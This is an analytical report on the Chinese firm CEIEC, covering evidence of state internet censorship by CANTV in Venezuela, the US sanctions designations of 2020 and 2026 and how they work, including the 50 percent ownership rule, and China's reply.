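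Evidence also links the copy to CONATEL, Venezuela's telecommunications regulator. The copy's server had hosted imitations of Gmail, Facebook and other services under Venezuelan web addresses. The registration records for those addresses listed a CONATEL phone number, and somebody changed the number on most of the records soon after researchers published them. VE sin Filtro argues that only staff at CONATEL's domain-name office could have done this so quickly. The evidence against CONATEL is circumstantial but fairly strong, while the evidence against CANTV comes from direct measurement.

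Days later, the censors began restricting access to the real site. NetBlocks (2019), an internet-monitoring group, reported new restrictions on 16 February. The site was still available through other Venezuelan providers and abroad, which would not have been the case if the fault had been at the site itself.

CANTV used DNS injection again in March 2020 against a site where health workers could register for payments from Guaidó's team. VE sin Filtro (2020) noted similarities to the earlier attack and found that public and private providers had also blocked related addresses.

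### Whose equipment was it?

Network measurements can show that CANTV blocked a site, and often how, but they seldom reveal who made the equipment. A forged reply doesn't include the maker's name, though sometimes a device has a known quirk that identifies it. The forged replies that VE sin Filtro recorded through outside servers all had the same odd expiry time of 327,680 seconds, but the group did not match this to a product or name a supplier. Seven years later, Azpúrua and Puyosa described CANTV's traffic-inspecting equipment but still did not identify its maker.

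Some evidence fits the Treasury's account. By early 2019, about two years after the Treasury says CEIEC's support began, CANTV was using SNI filtering and DNS injection, which both require traffic inspection. China's filters also use DNS injection. But manufacturers in several countries sell equipment that can do this, so neither the timing nor the technique points to CEIEC in particular.

Much of Venezuela's censorship also did not depend on CEIEC. Blocks began around 2014. Private companies block sites too, on CONATEL's orders, and the Treasury does not accuse CEIEC of supplying them. VE sin Filtro's index tracks blocks at providers such as Movistar and Digitel. CANTV's customers were generally the worst affected, according to the South China Morning Post's *US hits Chinese firm CEIEC with sanctions over Venezuela*.

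The phrase "Great Firewall" may also overstate Venezuela's internet controls. It could mean that CEIEC sold software derived from the Chinese system, or only that its product did a similar job. The Venezuelan blocks covered a few hundred web addresses at most, and people could still get around many of them with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere.

Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane complain that writers who accuse China of exporting authoritarianism rarely have solid evidence of how the transfer took place. The published case on CANTV has this weakness. The Treasury may have secret intelligence, and its claim that CEIEC supplied experts is quite plausible because the company already had large security contracts with the Venezuelan government. But the claim remains an allegation, whereas CANTV's own conduct is well documented.

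Venezuela's government said only that the company was "providing services", and pro-government media suggested that the sanctions would harm internet access. According to Global Voices, independent experts replied that CEIEC's projects had nothing to do with internet infrastructure. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's account of CEIEC's work for CANTV, though the experts may have meant only the cables and exchanges that connect people to the internet, not the equipment that filters traffic.

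### Wider claims, and ZTE's separate role

Some Venezuelan journalists accuse CEIEC of more than the Treasury does. William Peña, who covers telecommunications in Caracas, said in a 2020 interview that CEIEC ran software that gathered data on Venezuelans and helped the government control them through health care and subsidies. He also said the company helped the state spy on journalists and opposition leaders, slow internet connections and block digital broadcasts.

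Peña's claim about subsidies closely resembles the "homeland card" system, which ZTE helped to build. The identity card is linked to a database of people who receive food and other benefits. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe the database, now part of the Patria platform, as a tool of political control, but they do not list it among CEIEC's projects. Without better evidence, that part of Peña's account should not count against CEIEC.

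The claim about spying is harder to assess. Venezuela intercepts communications on a huge scale. In 2021 the authorities had Movistar, a private, Spanish-owned phone company, intercept more than 1.5 million lines, about a fifth of its customers, according to figures published by its parent company. That surveillance relied on the phone company's cooperation, and nothing about it suggests that CEIEC was involved.

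Ibéyise Pacheco claimed in an April 2021 opinion article that CEIEC had taken control of CANTV and was using its Caracas headquarters to try to hack the military software of hostile countries. Global Voices reports the claim but gives no supporting evidence. The Treasury had good reason to publicise such an operation, but it accused CEIEC only of helping CANTV.

### After Maduro

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The blocks stayed in place. VE sin Filtro had to refute rumours that X was available again, according to TechRadar's *No meaningful changes*. In March, protesters in Caracas demanded access to about 200 websites, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. CONATEL got a new director with industry experience that month, but censorship continued, according to the asylum agency's report (EUAA).

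The government began to relent on 17 September, when CONATEL announced that it had told internet providers to restore several news sites, according to Prado (2026), in *Conatel confirmó su rol como censor*. VE sin Filtro confirmed that morning that at least 14 domains were working. Azpúrua said the order proved that Maduro and Rodríguez could have lifted the blocks whenever they wanted. Martínez (2026), in *Gobierno venezolano admite censura y desbloquea selectivamente sitios web*, also treated it as an admission of censorship. The order is good evidence of who controlled the blocks, but it doesn't show whose equipment enforced them.

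Another 66 domains became accessible again on 25 September, according to La Verdad's *VE sin Filtro reporta el desbloqueo de 66 dominios* (2026). By then the government had agreed, in talks with the National Assembly elected in 2015, to lift blocks, according to Diaz's *ONG reporta que sigue la censura contra más de 160 portales* (2026). In the most recent count, the free-expression group Espacio Público found 13 websites still blocked, according to Confirmado's *Espacio Público reporta que 13 sitios web continúan bloqueados en Venezuela* (2026).

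| Count in 2026 | Monitoring group | Still blocked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | VE sin Filtro | 135 websites, 61 of them news outlets | Azpúrua and Puyosa |
| Early September | VE sin Filtro | 202 sites, 92 of them news | Prado |
| 26 September | VE sin Filtro | 166 domains, 62 of them news | La Verdad |
| 29 November | Espacio Público | 13 sites, and 21 more with irregular access | Confirmado |

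Espacio Público monitors a much shorter list, so its count of 13 in the last row does not mean that the number of blocks fell from 166 in two months. Espacio Público also found restrictions on ten VPNs. The government had not answered questions from United Nations experts about the blocks, according to Runrun.es' *El “Rodrigato” dejó en visto a expertos de la ONU* (2026).

Less is known about whether CEIEC itself still works in Venezuela. In March 2026 Azpúrua and Puyosa cited the company's "continued operations" there as a sign that it was evading sanctions, but they described no current contract, payment or staff. The US government has demanded that Rodríguez wind down the Chinese presence in the country, according to a memo to Congress from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Azpúrua and Puyosa expect expelling Chinese technology firms to badly disrupt the surveillance systems,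 which were still fully operational in February. But Ecuador's ECU 911 kept running for years after CEIEC's technical support ended, so working equipment in Caracas does not prove that the company is still there.

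## US sanctions on CEIEC, from 2006 to the Cuba listing of 2026

The first US penalties on CEIEC concerned weapons, not surveillance. From 2006 to 2008 the State Department penalised the company under what is now the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act. The act targets foreigners who send those countries goods that could help them build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its penalties typically last two years and cut a company off from US government contracts and sensitive American technology, but they do not affect its property or most of its private trade. The State Department seldom reveals what a penalised company shipped, so the penalties alone do not show how serious CEIEC's conduct was.

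### The designation of November 2020

The sanctions over Venezuela were much heavier. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, imposed them under Executive Order 13692, which President Barack Obama signed in March 2015. In its formal notice, OFAC (2020) cited a clause that covers anyone who has given material support, including goods or services, to "actions or policies that undermine democratic processes or institutions".

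OFAC therefore had to find that somebody had undermined democracy in Venezuela and that CEIEC had materially supported this. The alleged supply of technology and experts to CANTV and other state bodies was enough, and OFAC did not have to find that CEIEC itself had censored anyone. OFAC decided administratively, without a trial, and its notice gives the legal ground but not the evidence.

On 30 November 2020 OFAC added CEIEC to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), its main list of sanctioned people and organisations. The entry that OFAC (2020) published that day includes two longer versions of the company's name, which help banks recognise it. It also lists two addresses, the headquarters in Beijing and an office on the sixth floor of a tower in Las Mercedes, a business district of Caracas.

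A listing has two main effects. The first is a freeze on any property that CEIEC has in the United States or that Americans hold for it. CEIEC still owns the property but cannot sell, withdraw or move it without OFAC's permission, and whoever holds it must report it to OFAC. The Treasury did not say how much it expected to freeze. CEIEC sells mainly to governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia, so it may have had little property in the United States.

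The sanctions also generally bar American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone else inside the United States, from doing business with CEIEC. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the ban includes transactions that only pass through the country. This gives the sanctions much of their force abroad. If an African ministry paid CEIEC $5 million from its local bank, the bank would normally send the dollars through a correspondent bank in New York, which would have to freeze them. A payment in yuan through a Chinese bank need not pass through the United States.

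### The 50 percent rule

The freeze also covers any company in which CEIEC owns 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named that company. This matters because CEIEC has many subsidiaries. The following firms are invented.

| Firm | Owners | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| A | CEIEC 60%, private investors 40% | Yes, because CEIEC owns more than half |
| B | Firm A 50%, private investors 50% | Yes, because firm A is itself frozen and owns half |
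| C | CEIEC 40%, private investors 60% | No |
| D | CEC 100% | No, because CEC is not on the SDN List |

CEIEC's economic share of firm B is only 30% (60% of 50%), but OFAC assesses each ownership link separately and does not multiply the percentages. It also adds together the stakes of all sanctioned owners. If one of firm C's other investors were on the SDN List and held 10%, the combined stake would reach 50% and the freeze would apply. The rule depends on ownership, not control, so CEIEC could appoint firm C's manager without triggering it.

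The rule extends a freeze from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its owner. CEC owns CEIEC, so the freeze on CEIEC does not cover CEC or CEC's other subsidiaries. OFAC would have to list CEC itself to freeze their property, and it did not do so in 2020 or in November 2026. An American company still could not avoid the ban by paying CEC for work that CEIEC would carry out.

CEC faces other, narrower US restrictions. The Pentagon named it a Chinese military company in August 2020, three months before the action against CEIEC. Executive Order 14032, which President Joe Biden issued in June 2021, bars Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of CEC and certain other Chinese companies, but does not prevent ordinary trade with them. The Pentagon has since replaced its list of Chinese military companies with a broader one, which it expanded to nearly 200 entities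 on 8 June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026).

### The wind-down licence and the first replies

OFAC issued General License 38 on the same day because a sudden ban would have forced Americans with existing CEIEC contracts to break either the contract or the law. For 45 days, the licence allowed transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to ending business with CEIEC, such as settling a final bill, but not new orders. It ran until 14 January 2021, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Adds Chinese Entity to SDN List*.

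The Venezuelan government defended CEIEC by saying it was "providing services". This is a weak answer to the legal charge, because the executive order covers services as a form of support. The dispute was over what the services were for, which the government did not address in its reply. China's foreign ministry also objected and called on Washington to lift the sanctions.

### Military components for Cuba

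In the action of 5 November 2026, the State Department accused CEIEC of supplying Cuba's armed forces ministry, known as MINFAR, with components for military equipment. It did not accuse the company of helping Cuba to watch its citizens or censor the internet.

The legal basis, Executive Order 14404, was also new. President Donald Trump signed it on 1 May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an expansion of the existing Cuba sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US asset freezes. Among other targets, the order covers companies that support the Cuban government's security apparatus.

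Washington then used it against GAESA, the conglomerate run by Cuba's military, in May and against the port of Mariel in July, according to Ava Castillo's *Rubio Enforces Sanctions on Cuba's Oil Shipping Network; China Reacts* (2026). On 6 August the State Department targeted military purchasing by listing Tecnoimport, a GAESA subsidiary that imports military equipment, and Sociedad Mercantil Duna, a trading company, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Expands Cuba Sanctions Part 2* (2026).

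Fernandez (2026) gives the fullest account of the State Department's fact sheet, in *United States Targets Cuban Regime's Oil Networks, Chinese Firms*, and reports that CEIEC signed a contract with Duna in 2026 to export the components to MINFAR. Fernandez does not say what the components were for, how many CEIEC agreed to sell or at what price. Some news reports say CEIEC had already supplied them, but a contract does not show that they arrived.

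The State Department also listed a second Chinese company, Beijing H&C Technologies, for working with Duna on exports of military material. Beijing H&C is not affiliated with CEIEC; its parent belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a separate state-owned group with a similar name. The other targets that day were four oil-shipping companies, two Cuban state enterprises and two people with family ties to GAESA's past and present leaders.

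The accusation against CEIEC concerns its dealings with Duna, not surveillance, though both Chinese companies also sell security systems. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, blurred the difference by saying that military equipment from Cuba's foreign backers helped to "enable its brutal repression", as Human Events' *Rubio announces further sanctions on Cuban regime, foreign military support* (2026) reported. His broad claim about Cuba's armed forces did not identify any use of CEIEC's components against civilians. The American complaint about Chinese spying from Cuba is also separate. According to Robert Castillo, a State Department report in July said that China operated three of 18 known signals-intelligence sites on the island.

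The new listing changed little for Americans, who already could not deal with CEIEC, but it matters more to companies elsewhere. On the same day, OFAC declared that foreigners who operate in Cuba's electronics, manufacturing, marine or technology sectors could face sanctions themselves. These secondary sanctions can penalise foreigners for trade that involves no Americans. OFAC had already warned non-American companies about dealing with businesses that MINFAR owns, even those not on the SDN List, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Continues to Expand Cuba Sanctions*.

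### China's reply

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 6 November by calling cooperation with Cuba "open and transparent" and saying that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its companies. According to *Pekín rechaza las sanciones de EE UU a dos empresas chinas* (2026), published by the Cuban news site 14ymedio with the Spanish agency EFE, he did not answer the accusation about military supplies or say what the measures would be.

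Guo argued that the sanctions had no basis in international law or authorisation from the United Nations Security Council. He also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against conduct outside the United States, as Prensa Latina's *China defends cooperation with Cuba, rejects US sanctions* (2026) reported. This objection is stronger against secondary sanctions than against a freeze on property inside the United States, where the American government plainly has jurisdiction. It concerns whether Washington may punish the sale and leaves open whether the sale took place.

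Attal (2026) dates a Chinese objection to 7 November in *China opposes US sanctions on Chinese firms*, a report for Syria's state news agency. This was probably the same statement, a day late.

China can make American sanctions harder to apply. Faegre Drinker warns that foreign companies may face closer official scrutiny there if they investigate their supply chains to comply with another country's sanctions. The 50 percent rule requires this kind of investigation, because someone has to find out whether CEIEC owns half of a Chinese supplier. The warning predates the November listing, so it does not describe a reprisal for it.

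### Whether the Venezuela listing still stands

Nicolás Maduro, whose government CEIEC had supported, was captured in January 2026. This did not automatically end CEIEC's Venezuela listing, because a company stays on the SDN List until OFAC removes it. AI Analytics' *CEIEC*, a third-party copy of the US list, still had the company under the Venezuela programme in May 2026.

OFAC's *Cyber-related and Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Cuba Designations; Publication of Cuba-related Determination* (November 2026) includes Beijing H&C among the organisations newly added to the SDN List, but not CEIEC, most likely because CEIEC was already on the list and OFAC amended its existing entry. The Venezuela listing therefore probably still stands. If so, CEIEC is now sanctioned on two separate grounds, and a further improvement in relations between Washington and Caracas would not be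 enough to get it removed from the list.

### What the sanctions changed

The best evidence that the sanctions hurt CEIEC's business comes from Ecuador, where they complicated talks on a new support contract for ECU 911 because the country uses the US dollar. But Ecuador had already let the old contract lapse, so the sanctions at most made it harder for CEIEC to win the customer back. It is unclear whether any other government cancelled or avoided a contract because of the sanctions.

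CEIEC also lost direct access to American suppliers. Hewlett Packard, for example, could no longer sell it data storage for another system like ECU 911. This is probably more of a nuisance than a barrier, because most of ECU 911's components were Chinese.

The strongest evidence that CEIEC kept exporting is the US government's case over Cuba. The alleged contract dates from 2026, and Duna did not exist until November 2022, according to OFAC, so CEIEC must have begun dealing with it after the first listing. If the accusation is true, almost six years on the SDN List did not stop CEIEC from selling military goods to a government hostile to Washington. But one contract of unknown value is weak evidence of the company's total sales. A better measure would compare its foreign contracts before and after 2020 with those of a similar Chinese exporter that the United States had not sanctioned.

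The sanctions will probably have a limited effect. CEIEC's customers are mostly governments, and Chinese state banks have financed some of its largest projects. Bolivia's loans for BOL-110 were in yuan, and a future deal financed the same way could avoid American banks altogether. A government that is itself under US sanctions, as Cuba's is, also has less to lose by buying from a sanctioned supplier.

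CEIEC could also weaken the effect of the sanctions by renaming subsidiaries. The freeze would still apply to a renamed firm if CEIEC owned at least half of it, but banks might find the firm harder to recognise. It has not been established whether CEIEC has done this.

The sanctions had no obvious effect on censorship in Venezuela, since CANTV was still blocking websites years later. A ban on future dealings could not disable equipment already installed. It may have made repairs and upgrades harder, but the continued blocking suggests that any difficulty was manageable.
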